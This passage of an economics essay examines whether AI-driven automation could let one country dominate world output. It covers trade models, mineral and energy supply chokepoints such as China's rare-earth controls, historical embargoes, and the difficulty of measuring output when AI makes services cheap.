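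The credibility of the threat depends on the speed of growth. If output fell by two-thirds, an economy growing at 18 percent a year would need more than six years to recover, while one that doubled every year would need about 19 months. Davidson thinks a government might accept a short setback in return for lasting dominance, particularly if output eventually doubled within weeks. But the leader would first have to survive the setback, at a time when it depended most on equipment it could not yet make.

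### Factories abroad with owners at home

American companies could also own the German factories. Suppose an American-owned robot factory in Germany adds $10 billion of value, pays $1 billion in wages and makes $9 billion in profit. If Germany taxes the profit at 25 percent, Germans receive $3.25 billion in wages and taxes, and the American owners keep $6.75 billion. German GDP rises by the full $10 billion, though about two thirds of the income goes to Americans.

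Forethought raises the possibility that American companies could gradually buy most of the world's physical capital in this way. The world has about $400 trillion of capital, so companies spending $1 trillion a year would need 200 years to buy half of it, even if their purchases didn't push up prices. They would do better to build new robots abroad and reinvest the profits, if the robots could multiply quickly.

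The host country would also have some control over foreign-owned factories. Germany could raise taxes, limit how much profit leaves the country or seize the factories. American investors might own most of the world's robots and still depend on other governments to let them use the income. Robots in America would give the United States more secure economic power, even if they earned less.

### A model of AI gains in 76 economies

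Economists at Harvard's Growth Lab and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have estimated how trade could spread the gains from less dramatic AI progress (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026, *AI Meets Trade*). They assume AI raises productivity by 30 percent on the tasks it can help with. They multiply this by the share of such tasks in each industry and by the expected rise in the share of firms that use AI, then put the results into a trade model with 76 economies and 45 industries.

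In the central scenario, firms adopt AI about as quickly as they adopted computers and the internet. Over the next ten years, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Mexico and Colombia are near the bottom of that range, while Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States are near the top. Cheaper imports from countries that use AI account for up to half of the gains in some Latin American and eastern European countries.

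A country can't rely on those imports alone. Filippucci and colleagues ran the model once for each country, assuming that this country did not adopt AI while all the others did. The median OECD country gained only about 0.03 percentage points a year. Its imports became cheaper, but its exporters had to compete with foreign firms whose costs had fallen. Britain and Israel had particularly large losses of competitiveness, about 0.2 points a year, because they export many services that AI makes cheaper.

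Followers do much worse here than in the two-country formula, where the rest of the world could buy several times as much without producing more. In the formula, other countries make different goods from the leader's, and these become more valuable as the leader's goods become abundant. In the OECD and Growth Lab model, they also sell close substitutes for their competitors' goods, so their export prices fall. A country that sells something the leader needs and can't easily make could do well from the leader's growth, while one that sells legal advice or software might gain almost nothing.

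Trade might also help followers adopt AI themselves. In an optimistic scenario where firms learn a lot from foreign suppliers, Filippucci and colleagues find that Mexico's gains roughly triple and those of several central and eastern European countries rise by 30 to 40 percent. But the ranking of countries changes little.

None of this would bring the United States close to half of world output. Even if AI added 0.95 percentage points a year to American growth and only 0.1 points everywhere else, the American share would rise from 25 percent to less than 27 percent over the decade. But the model covers only the gains from using AI, not the profits of the companies that produce it. In the model, competition passes those companies' productivity gains on to users as lower prices. If one American company kept a monopoly for years, its customers would gain less than in the model and the United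 States would gain more.

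## Could suppliers of minerals and energy hold an automating economy back?

Suppliers of minerals and energy could slow an automating economy for months or years, though the economy could probably find ways around them eventually. Full automation would let a country build more robots and factories, but not add to its deposits of minerals such as copper. As machines become plentiful, production depends more on whatever machines can't make, and the owners of those things can charge more.

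Economists call the owners' gain resource rent, which is the price of a resource minus the cost of producing it, where the cost includes an ordinary profit on the equipment. If a tonne of copper costs $6,000 to produce and sells for $10,000, the rent is $4,000. If the price then doubles to $20,000 and the cost stays the same, the rent rises to $14,000.

### What a fixed resource earns

Suppose that resources earn 5 percent of an economy's income and machines earn the other 95 percent. The supply of resources is fixed, and the stock of machines grows tenfold. What happens next depends on σ, which here measures how easily producers can replace resources with machines. The ratio of resource income to machine income changes by a factor of

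10^((1 − σ)/σ)

If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and the ratio stays at 5:95. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the ratio rises tenfold to 50:95. Resource owners then receive 50/145, or about 34 percent, of income.

| σ | Output after machines grow tenfold | Price of the resource | Resource share of income | Share after machines grow a hundredfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 9.3 times | 3.1 times | 1.6% | 0.5% |
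| 1 | 8.9 times | 8.9 times | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 6.9 times | 48 times | 34% | 84% |

With σ at 0.5, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however many machines the country builds.

Resource ownership also matters. Suppose the United States starts with a quarter of world income, buys all its resources abroad and increases its machines tenfold while other countries' production stays the same. Leaving aside any fall in its export prices, its share of world income would reach 72 percent if σ were 1, but only 47 percent if σ were 0.5. With the lower σ, its output would grow less, and foreign resource owners would receive a third of it.

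Trammell and Korinek doubt that resources will put a hard limit on growth in the foreseeable future. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not rising appreciably. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. They therefore concentrate on the case where σ is 1. In that case, with a resource share of 5 percent, each percentage point of yearly technical progress supports 20 percent yearly growth in output. Without technical progress, growth would eventually stop, but with Korinek and Suh's figures for investment and wear, the machine stock could first multiply almost a billionfold.

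The steady share is only weak evidence that σ is close to 1, because mines have expanded along with factories. It doesn't show what would happen if machines multiplied tenfold within a few years and mining couldn't keep up.

### A small bill and a large stoppage

A supplier can have power over an economy without earning much from it. For example, several of the 17 metals called rare earths go into the strong permanent magnets in electric motors. The International Energy Agency calculates that tripling rare earth prices would add only 0.1 percent to the cost of a car. But a car factory that can't get magnets may have to stop production.

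A supplier can gain leverage by earning a large income or by stopping supply, but using one can mean giving up the other. A supplier that stops exporting earns nothing, though it may earn more by selling somewhat less if buyers have few alternatives. The Democratic Republic of the Congo restricted cobalt exports in 2025, which was the main reason cobalt prices rose by about 130 percent. A country whose exports fell by half while the price rose that much would earn 15 percent more.

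A threat to stop supply is most credible when the supplier would lose little revenue and the buyer would lose a lot. A long embargo would hurt a country that lives on oil exports more than withholding a few metals would hurt China.

### Who mines and who refines

The materials in the table matter to different parts of an automated economy. The rare-earth shares, which are for 2024, and the copper figures come from the IEA. The gallium figures come from the US Geological Survey's annual review, *Mineral Commodity Summaries* (2026), and the cobalt figures come from Langford, writing in the mining trade press.

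| Needed for | Material | Mining | Processing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some kinds of chip | Gallium | mostly a by-product of aluminium production | China makes 99% of new low-purity gallium |
| Motors in robots and vehicles | Magnet rare earths | China, 60% | China refines 91% and makes 94% of the magnets |
| Batteries | Cobalt | DR Congo, about 76% | China, over 75% |
| Power cables and transformers | Copper | Latin America and the Caribbean, about 40% | China has half of smelting capacity |

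China is the largest refiner of 19 of the 20 strategic minerals that the IEA follows most closely, with an average share of around 70 percent, according to Electric Energy Online (2026). The exception is nickel, where Indonesia leads. *US mineral supply chains remain exposed to China chokehold* reports that the United States imports all of its gallium, natural graphite and yttrium, and that China supplies 70 percent of its rare-earth imports.

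This would be a much bigger problem if the United States led than if China did, because China already has the refineries. China still depends on imports for most of its crude oil and much of its copper ore.

China's position as a mineral supplier comes more from its industry than from its geology. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) finds that China was the largest producer of 39 minerals in 2023, but that its share of world reserves was small relative to its share of production. Such a gap can arise when other countries stop producing a mineral, as Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany did with gallium between 2013 and 2016.

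Refineries are machines, so an automating country could build its own. That would weaken China's hold over refining, but the new refineries would still need ore. In the long run, the owners of the best deposits seem more likely than the owners of today's refineries to collect high rents.

### How long new supply takes

In 2021 the IEA estimated that mining projects had taken more than 16 years on average to go from discovery to first production. Refineries don't depend on finding a deposit, but buyers outside China can wait several years for some of the equipment for processing rare earths. For minerals in general, refining projects outside the dominant country cost from 20 percent to over 150 percent more to build, and about 50 percent more to run.

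Some of the know-how is also scarce. One technique that improves magnets is heavily patented, and only one company outside China supplies the equipment for it. That company reportedly charges more than ten times the Chinese price.

The IEA estimates that, outside China, existing mines and their planned expansions would meet about half of the demand for magnet rare earths in 2035. Refineries would meet a quarter and magnet factories well under a fifth. Closing these gaps would cost about $60 billion over ten years, which is little compared with what technology companies spend on data centres. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for a country determined to become the world's largest economy.

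Copper may be harder to replace because an economy needs so much of it. The IEA expects supply from current and planned mines to fall 25 percent short of demand in 2035, and its forecast doesn't include a surge in robot building.

### China's rare-earth controls

In April 2025, during a trade dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, their compounds and magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Carmakers in the United States, Europe and elsewhere struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or temporarily closed plants. China then granted licences, and exports recovered over the following months.

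In October China announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths and covered processing equipment and technology. Foreign companies would also have needed a licence to trade parts made outside China that contained Chinese rare earths or were made with Chinese technology. The IEA estimates that full enforcement would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, including more than $1.5 trillion each in the United States and Europe. This figure is the value of products that need the materials, not a forecast of lost output, because companies could use stocks, redesign products or find other suppliers.

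The October rules never took full effect. In November 2025, after Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, China paused them for a year. The pause was part of a wider deal in which the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export-control rule. China gained something from its threat, although it is hard to say how much of the deal was due to rare earths.

On 9 November 2026 China extended the pause by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The licences for the original seven elements are still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China has also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but it still prohibits sales to the American military (Global Times, *China extends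 suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026).

These short extensions let China keep the threat while it negotiates, but they also give buyers a reason to prepare. European prices for gallium and two of the restricted rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, have been around five times Chinese prices, so new producers outside China can charge far more than Chinese producers do at home. The United States has announced a stockpile called Project Vault, which USGS (2026) describes as focused on rare earths, lithium, nickel and similar metals.

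### Electricity for data centres

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). In April 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) expected their use to reach 950 terawatt-hours by 2030, about 3 percent of the world's electricity. Its November outlook puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

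That means growth of about 16 percent a year. If consumption doubled every year instead, data centres would need over 15,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, about half of all the electricity the IEA expects the world to use. More efficient chips would reduce that amount, but the growth in the official forecast is still far from explosive.

Electricity grids are a major limit. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports from the November outlook that 93 large AI sites would have a combined capacity of around 50 gigawatts. This is about as much as Britain uses at its peak. Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) notes that in some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than current peak demand.

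The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory chips and advanced chip packaging as bottlenecks. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70 percent in 2025, according to Eco-Business's *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*, and some American developers are generating their own power from gas because grid connections take too long.

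Nearly everything on that list is equipment or construction, which automation could eventually speed up. In Binder's simulation, however, the first doubling of electricity generation still took years. The United States produces a lot of gas, so these domestic delays are probably a bigger problem for it than a foreign fuel embargo would be.

Foreign energy supplies can still matter indirectly. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz during the 2026 conflict in the Middle East disrupted supplies of aluminium, helium and sulphur as well as oil and gas. Refiners of copper, nickel and rare earths need sulphuric acid, which is made from sulphur. In May, China restricted its exports of the acid, and prices rose so much that acid became the largest cost in producing some minerals. A shortage several steps earlier in production could therefore cut off a robot maker's supply of a metal.

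### The cotton shortage of 1861 to 1865

The Confederacy, formed by the slave states that left the United States in 1861, thought it could use cotton to force Britain to take its side. Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina had declared in 1858 that "cotton is king". Britain's largest manufacturing industry ran on cotton, and about 80 percent of that cotton came from the American South.

Southern planters and merchants held back much of the 1861 cotton crop to put pressure on Britain and France. The Union navy then blockaded Southern ports, so the Confederacy couldn't export much even when it wanted to. In 1862 Britain imported less than 40 percent as much raw cotton as in 1860. The price of American cotton in Liverpool roughly quadrupled during the Civil War, and late in 1862 around half a million people in the Lancashire cotton districts depended on relief.

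Britain never recognised the Confederacy or tried to break the blockade. Its mills had large stocks of cotton and unsold cloth when the war began. India, Egypt and Brazil grew more cotton, and British engineers adapted machines to handle the shorter, dirtier Indian fibre. By 1865 cotton imports were back to about 70 percent of their 1860 level. War with the Union would also have been expensive, and many British people opposed slavery.

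The blockade also took away the Confederacy's ability to bargain. A supplier gets concessions by offering to resume sales, and the Confederacy could no longer promise that. China's position in 2025 was much stronger, because it could grant licences as soon as it had a deal.

The United States was again Britain's main source of cotton by the 1870s, after the shortage had ended. Emergency suppliers often lose their customers when the cheaper source returns, which helps explain why private companies hesitate to build refineries that would be profitable only during an embargo.

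### The oil embargo of 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut their output and stopped selling oil to the United States and several other countries that supported Israel. The cuts removed only about 7 percent of world supply, but the official price rose from about $3 a barrel to almost $12 within three months.

A fourfold rise in price for a 7 percent loss of supply, taken at face value, implies an elasticity of demand of only about 0.05. The true figure was probably higher, because exporters set the official price and frightened buyers hoarded oil. But drivers and factories clearly had few alternatives in the short run, and the price rise contributed to a deep recession.

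The price rise earned oil producers a lot of money, but the embargo was a poor way to punish particular countries. Oil companies could redirect oil from other producers to the United States, so the shortage spread across all importers. The Arab producers lifted the embargo on the United States in March 1974 without getting the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded.

Importers then spent years adapting to high prices. They drilled in Alaska and the North Sea, built nuclear power stations and bought more efficient cars. The members of OPEC, the main group of oil exporters, produced about half of the world's oil in 1973 but less than a third by 1985. The price collapsed the following year. Importing countries also founded the IEA in 1974 and agreed to hold emergency stocks, which they used on a record scale in March 2026.

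### When a stoppage would hurt a leader most

Buyers couldn't quickly replace Arab oil, but producers elsewhere kept selling. The Confederacy dominated the cotton market, but its buyers had stocks and could get cotton grown in other places. China's control of rare earths is stronger than either in some respects, because one government decides on exports and there are few other refiners. Copper producers would find it much harder to act together, since dozens of countries mine the metal and each would gain by selling while the others held back.

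A fast-growing leader would be unusually vulnerable to supply disruptions. A year without growth would leave an economy that doubles every year half as large as it would have been, while an economy growing by 3 percent a year would be about 3 percent smaller. A leader that was six months ahead would lose a third of its lead if a two-month shortage, as long as the disruption in April and May 2025, stopped all of its growth.

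An automating economy might pay enormous prices to avoid being held back, as it might for ASML's machines. Many suppliers would accept, but a rival might refuse. If China expected to fall far behind a growing United States, delaying it by six months could be worth more to China than any price for a few thousand tonnes of metal, especially if China used the time to catch up in AI.

Stockpiling is a cheap defence. The IEA estimates that stocks of 11 high-risk materials would cost countries other than the dominant supplier less than $900 million a year in total. But stocks run down faster in a growing economy. If consumption doubled every year, a stock equal to one year's current use would last about nine months. A leader would therefore have to base its purchases on the consumption it expected, and preferably make them before its suppliers noticed its plans.

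### Could AI find a way round?

AI could help find deposits, design magnets with fewer scarce metals and run refineries that now depend on experienced workers. Investors are already putting more money into AI for exploration and extraction. Substitution can also work without advanced AI. After China restricted exports of rare earths in 2010, Japan's government and companies worked together to use less of them, and the country's total demand is now 30 percent lower than in 2010.

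Better designs wouldn't remove every delay. Suppose a mine takes 12 years of exploration, studies and permits, followed by four years of construction. If AI cut the first stage to two years but not the second, the mine would still take six years to open. Demand that doubled every year would rise 64-fold in that time. Robots could shorten construction too, but the first robots would need metal from existing mines.

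Mineral supplies would constrain an automating country less in the long run. Rare earths are widespread in the Earth's crust at low concentrations, so with enough energy and machinery a country could use much poorer ores. Supply could then grow, whereas the worked example treats it as fixed. The cost would rise, but rare earths make up such a small part of most products that an automated economy could afford to pay many times today's price. Copper is a larger part of the cost of cables and transformers, so using poorer copper ores would raise their cost more.

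Recycling would do little to reduce a fast-growing economy's need for mined metal. The IEA expects average recycling rates for important energy minerals to rise from around 10 percent today to almost 20 percent by 2040. But if robot production doubled every year and each robot lasted five years, the number wearing out each year would be only about 3 percent of the number being built. Even if all their metal were recycled, almost all the metal for new robots would still come from mines until growth slowed.

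## How can dominance be measured when AI makes services cheap?

A country's share of world output depends on which prices we use to value that output. AI could change prices so much that the same country's share in the same year would be 99 percent by one calculation and 27 percent by another.

Suppose the leader makes 1 unit of goods and 1 unit of services a year, the rest of the world makes 3 of each, and every unit costs $1. The leader produces $2 of the world's $8 of output, or 25 percent. AI then multiplies the leader's services a thousandfold. A unit of goods still costs $1, but the price of a unit of services falls to a tenth of a cent everywhere.

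At the old prices, the leader now makes $1,001 of the world's $1,007, or 99.4 percent. At the new prices, its thousand units of services are worth $1, as much as its single unit was before, so it still makes $2. Its share rises to 40 percent only because the value of the other countries' services has fallen from $3 to less than a cent.

If the price falls to a ten-thousandth instead, the leader's services bring in only 10 cents. Its income drops from $2 to $1.10, but its share is about 27 percent, slightly higher than at the start. Other countries could also switch to making something else. If the price fell to a thousandth and they gave up services to make 6 units of goods, the leader's share would return to 25 percent.

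### Real, nominal and chained output

Nominal output values each year's production at that year's prices. Real output removes the effect of price changes, so inflation isn't counted as growth. In the example, 40 percent is a share of nominal output and 99.4 percent is a share of real output at the old prices.

Measuring output at old prices gives absurd results when one product becomes vastly more abundant than the rest. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, imagines someone turning the oceans into orange juice. Measured at the previous day's prices, output would have grown enormously, but people near a beach would just have free orange juice.

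Many statistical agencies avoid this problem with chained indexes. They compare each period with the next, using prices from both, and multiply the results. Each product's growth then counts roughly in proportion to its current share of spending. If services make up half of output and grow by 10 percent while goods stay the same, output grows by about 5 percent. If services have become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of output, the same growth adds 1 percent.

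The table applies all three methods to the example. The chained figures assume that the price falls steadily as the quantity rises.

| Prices used | Leader's share if services fall to a thousandth of the old price | Leader's share if they fall to a ten-thousandth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old prices | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Chained prices | 91% | 67% |
| New prices | 40% | 27% |

In the middle column, the leader's chained output rises about 32-fold, but the leader can't buy any more goods than before. This is a problem for forecasts that compound real growth rates, as Latham-Proença's and Davidson's do. Forethought acknowledges that its models treat output as a single quantity, so all three methods would give the same answer in its charts. With many products, a country could grow much faster than the rest of the world in real terms for decades while its share of world income rose far less.

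Estimates of AI output already differ greatly depending on whether they adjust for falling prices. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) treats American AI as a separate country that imports electricity and labour and sells AI services to everyone else. At current prices, its output rose from $42 billion in 2023 to $251 billion in 2025. Measured with a chained index in 2023 dollars, its 2025 output was $31.2 trillion, about as much as the whole American economy produces. That output could not have bought $31 trillion of houses and cars, because it was worth only $251 billion at 2025 prices.

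Falling prices cancelled out most of the sector's growth in quantity, but its income still rose sixfold in two years. Korinek and McKelvey compare this to Bhagwati's immiserizing growth because of the falling prices, but the comparison goes too far, since immiserizing growth leaves a country worse off.

### Prices at home and abroad

In the example so far, services cost the same everywhere. Suppose instead that robots perform them in person, so the leading country can't export the services. They then cost a tenth of a cent there and still cost $1 elsewhere.

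At market exchange rates, the leader makes $2 and the others make $6, so its share is still 25 percent. Purchasing power parity values a service at the same price in every country, but someone has to choose that price. The leader's share is 99.4 percent at the other countries' prices and 40 percent at its own. A standard compromise, which takes the geometric average of the two ratios of the leader's output to the others', gives 91 percent. The leader's people would have far more services, but the country could buy no more from abroad than before.

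Today, the difference between the two measures usually runs the other way, and rich countries look larger at market exchange rates. Suppose a worker makes 10 phone cases an hour in a rich country and 2 in a poor one, while barbers in both countries give one haircut an hour. Trade keeps the price of a phone case at about $3 in both places, so factory workers can earn up to $30 an hour in the rich country and $6 in the poor one. Barbers could work in factories instead, so they have to earn about as much. So a haircut costs $30 in the rich country and $6 in the poor one, even though the barbers are equally productive.

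Economists call this the Balassa–Samuelson effect. It helps explain why China's economy is larger than America's at purchasing power parity but smaller at market exchange rates.

AI could strengthen or reverse the effect. If robots made exports much more cheaply but people still cut hair and looked after children, wages and local prices in the leading country might rise, and its economy would look larger at market exchange rates. If AI mainly made local services cheap, the country's economy would look larger at purchasing power parity. Under full automation, the price of a haircut would depend on the cost of running a robot instead of on what a barber could earn in a factory, so the usual link between high productivity and expensive services might disappear.

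### Spending moves to whatever stays scarce

A string quartet needs as many musicians and as much time to perform a piece today as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers have become far more productive and their pay has risen, so musicians' pay has to rise too or musicians will find other work. Concerts therefore get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The economist William Baumol used this example to explain what people now call Baumol's cost disease. If people don't buy much more of the things that get cheaper, a growing share of their spending goes to everything else.

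The same increase in automated services can have very different effects on measured growth, depending on their share of spending. Suppose the quantity of automated services doubles every year and everything else grows by 1 percent. The economy grows by about 50 percent a year if automated services make up half of spending, about 11 percent if they make up 10 percent, and only about 3 percent if they make up 2 percent.

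Computers have already had this kind of effect. Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desktop computers than in the 1970s, but are nowhere near 100 million times more productive.

The cost disease isn't inevitable, because people can find substitutes. Most listeners now hear string quartets on recordings, which cost almost nothing to copy. If robots became good substitutes for nurses and cooks, nursing and cooking would get cheap too. Trammell and Korinek conclude that economic theory can't predict the relative prices of the services people still provide after automation.

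New products can have a similar effect even when machines make everything. In one of Trammell's models, the supply of each product eventually becomes unlimited, but by then people spend money only on newer, scarcer products. Measured growth never speeds up, although people can have unlimited amounts of more and more products. Trammell compares this to books. Anyone can open as many free digital copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books.

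Measured growth rates can distort comparisons between countries. Suppose food production grows 5 percent a year in two countries, but one also invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows 1 percent a year. As its people spend more on concerts, its measured growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. Compounding the two countries' growth rates for long enough would make its economy appear smaller, even though it had just as much food and music as well.

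Comparing both countries' output in the same year, at the same prices, avoids that mistake. Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide to which countries are more prosperous at a given time, but he objects to using it to compare different technological futures. He gives about even odds that real GDP growth will peak at no more than ten times today's rate, which for the world would be around the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. His reasons include bottlenecks, such as natural beaches and human contact, and the possibility that new products hold measured growth down even as AI transforms the economy. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that slow GDP growth wouldn't prove that AI had changed little.

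### Better models and free services

A price index also has to allow for changes in quality. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) gives the example of American computer prices, which fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018 according to the official index. This means that a computer with the features of a standard 2005 model would have cost three quarters less in 2018. Few people still wanted a computer like that, so the prices buyers actually paid didn't fall by that much.

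AI models are harder to adjust for quality, because a new model often replaces an old one at a similar price. An index that follows each model's own price misses the improvement. A hedonic index estimates how prices vary with capability and then tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, calculates both indexes for January 2025 to July 2026. Individual models' prices per token (a word or part of a word) fell by about 7 percent a year, while prices adjusted for capability fell by about 40 percent a year. The 95 percent interval for the adjusted estimate is wide, from 10 to 59 percent.

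Korinek and McKelvey find a much faster fall in prices, of 94 percent a year. They track the cheapest model at each level of performance, while Zhu's index covers list prices across the whole range of models. They also account for answers getting longer, which makes each answer more expensive.

The choice of index greatly affects estimates of AI output. According to Korinek and McKelvey, American spending on inference (the use of trained models) rose 2.4-fold in 2025. The table shows how much inference output rose that year if prices fell at each of these rates.

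| Price index | Yearly fall in price | Rise in inference output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each model's own price | 7% | 2.6 times |
| Zhu's index, adjusted for capability | 40% | 4 times |
| Korinek and McKelvey's index | 94% | 39 times |

If the product is a completed task instead of a token, even the direction of the price change is unclear. Zhu couldn't establish that the quality-adjusted price of a completed task had fallen, though the data covered few of the cheapest models. Capability is also hard to measure. When Zhu removed six tests that might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but under some methods the estimated price fall was much smaller. Calculating output requires knowing how much better one model is than another, which a ranking doesn't show.

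Free services can cause the opposite problem by making output look smaller. If a family replaces a $3,000-a-year tutor with a free AI tutor that teaches equally well, recorded spending on tutoring falls by $3,000 a year. The family will probably spend the money on something else, but the figures won't show that it now has both the tutoring and the new purchase.

Korinek and McKelvey partly avoid this problem by estimating AI output from the computing power used, so their estimate includes free use. Another approach, GDP-B, uses surveys of how much money people would accept to give up a product. Trammell thinks perfect surveys could solve the standard problem of valuing new products, but not the deeper problem that people's priorities change as they get richer.

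Official statistics will probably adapt slowly. In the Technology Policy Institute interview *Beyond GDP, with Diane Coyle*, the economist called the 2025 revision of the international rules for measuring GDP very incremental. Countries will take several years to adopt even that. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes accounts that would separately show AI capital, AI services and changes in how households use their time.

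### Living standards

Real consumption per person at purchasing power parity, with an allowance for free services, is the best of these measures for comparing living standards. A country's share of world output is a poor one, because it can fall while the country's people get richer. *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, which uses trade models and data from 1960 to 2020, finds that rapid productivity growth in Japan and China substantially reduced the American share of world income but made Americans better off overall, because the world could produce more.

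Averages also don't show who gets the output. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that people in two countries with similar technology could live very differently if one country concentrated ownership and the other used automation to shorten working hours and improve health and education.

### Buying other countries' goods

Nominal income at market exchange rates is the best starting point for measuring how much a country can buy from others. National income is better than GDP here, because it adds what residents earn abroad and subtracts what foreigners earn in the country. For example, it counts an American company's profits from its German factories as American.

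AI could make GDP especially misleading, because a company can move the legal ownership of a model to another country without moving any data centres. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved intellectual property there, but Irish people did not become a quarter richer.

Share and absolute income also measure different things. In the example where the price of services falls to a thousandth of its original level, the leader can buy no more goods than before, but the other countries' income has halved. If they all bid for the same copper mine, the leader would be in a much stronger position than before.

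This kind of power can show up in wealth before it shows up in income. If investors expect an AI company's profits to rise tenfold, its shares can rise long before the profits arrive, and the company can use them to buy foreign firms. But if the owners of $10 trillion of AI shares all tried to sell them to buy farmland and mines, share prices would fall and the price of those assets would rise, so the owners could buy less than $10 trillion suggests. Share prices also depend on expectations, which can change overnight.

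### Capacity for further growth

A country's future growth depends most on whether it can make more machines. In the example, the leader produces a thousand times as many services but only one in four units of goods. If the goods are robots and power stations, and the extra services don't help to build them, the leader's share of the capacity for growth is still 25 percent. If the services include engineering that doubles what its factories can make, its share rises to 40 percent.

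Kokotajlo used a measure like this in the comments on Forethought's essay. When he predicted that a leader would soon have more than half of world output, he meant output weighted by its usefulness for future growth. Davidson answered in terms of physical capital, valued by its usefulness to the new economy. A measure of this kind fits the argument better than GDP does, but nobody publishes one. Calculating it would require knowing which machines would be bottlenecks in a future economy.

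Physical measures are easier to obtain. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI computing capacity rose roughly tenfold, from the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2023 to 10.7 million in 2025. This measure doesn't depend on the price of AI services, and it gives some idea of how many AI workers a country could run. But it leaves out improvements in software and, because it is based on processing speed, improvements in memory and in the connections between chips.

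Measuring energy use would cover both factories and data centres. Trammell suggests it for tracking how quickly humanity uses up the resources of the universe, and it would suit a race to capture solar energy in space. On Earth it can mislead, because a country with inefficient chips uses more electricity to do the same work.

In *Power of Nations*, the political scientist Michael Beckley proposes a measure of what a country has left after meeting its own needs. He multiplies GDP by GDP per person, since a large, poor population consumes most of what it produces. China lost the Opium Wars of the nineteenth century even though its GDP and defence budget were more than twice Britain's and it had 800,000 soldiers against the 7,000 that Britain sent. Britain comes out far ahead on Beckley's measure.

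The measure captures something important about Britain and China, but it would work less well for an automated economy, because dividing by population doesn't account for the output used to replace worn-out machines. The formula also magnifies errors in GDP, since a tenfold rise in GDP with a constant population raises a country's score a hundredfold. At the old prices in the example, the leader's output rises about 500-fold, so its score would rise about 250,000-fold, even though it could buy no more foreign goods than before.

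## Is any country's economy pulling ahead because of AI so far?

So far, no country's economy is clearly pulling ahead because of AI. American companies spend far more on AI than companies anywhere else, and the American economy had a strong third quarter in 2026. But over the whole year, the IMF expects it to grow slightly more slowly than the rest of the world.

### Growth and shares of output in 2026

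In the table, the American and EU growth rates are full-year forecasts. The Chinese rate is the official figure for the first nine months, reported by Xinhua in *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). The American and Chinese shares at purchasing power parity are IMF projections from Statistics Times' *projected world gdp ranking*.

| | Growth in 2026 | Share of world output, market exchange rates | Share of world output, purchasing power parity |
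| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 2.3% | 25.5% | 14.5% |
| China | 4.6% | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| European Union | 1.4% | 17.8% | 14% |

At market exchange rates, the American economy is growing about 0.4 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the world. The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put world growth in 2026 at 2.6 percent on this measure, and it would be about 2.7 percent without the United States. The usual figure for world growth, 3.1 percent, is higher because it gives extra weight to fast-growing countries with low prices, such as India.

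The United States is also expected to contribute less to world growth in 2026 than its share of world output. It accounts for 9.9 percent of the expected growth, compared with 26.6 percent for China and 17 percent for India, according to The American Bazaar. These figures use purchasing power parity, as Voronoi's *Who's Powering Global Economic Growth in 2026?* explains. By that measure, the United States produces 14.5 percent of world output.

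The American share has also slipped since 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. It was then 15.5 percent at purchasing power parity, and China's was 18.9 percent, according to the World Bank's *ICP 2021*. Such small changes are hard to trust, though. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, points out that successive international price surveys raised or lowered estimates of China's GDP by 40, 21, 16 and 5 percent. He prefers market exchange rates for comparing economic power, but they can also change a country's share more in a year than growth does.

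### One strong quarter

The United States did not outgrow China in the third quarter of 2026, even though it was a very good quarter for the American economy. The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). (An annual rate is how much the economy would grow if it kept up the quarter's pace for a year.) China's economy grew by 1.2 percent in the third quarter, or about 4.9 percent at an annual rate, according to China.com.cn's *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026).

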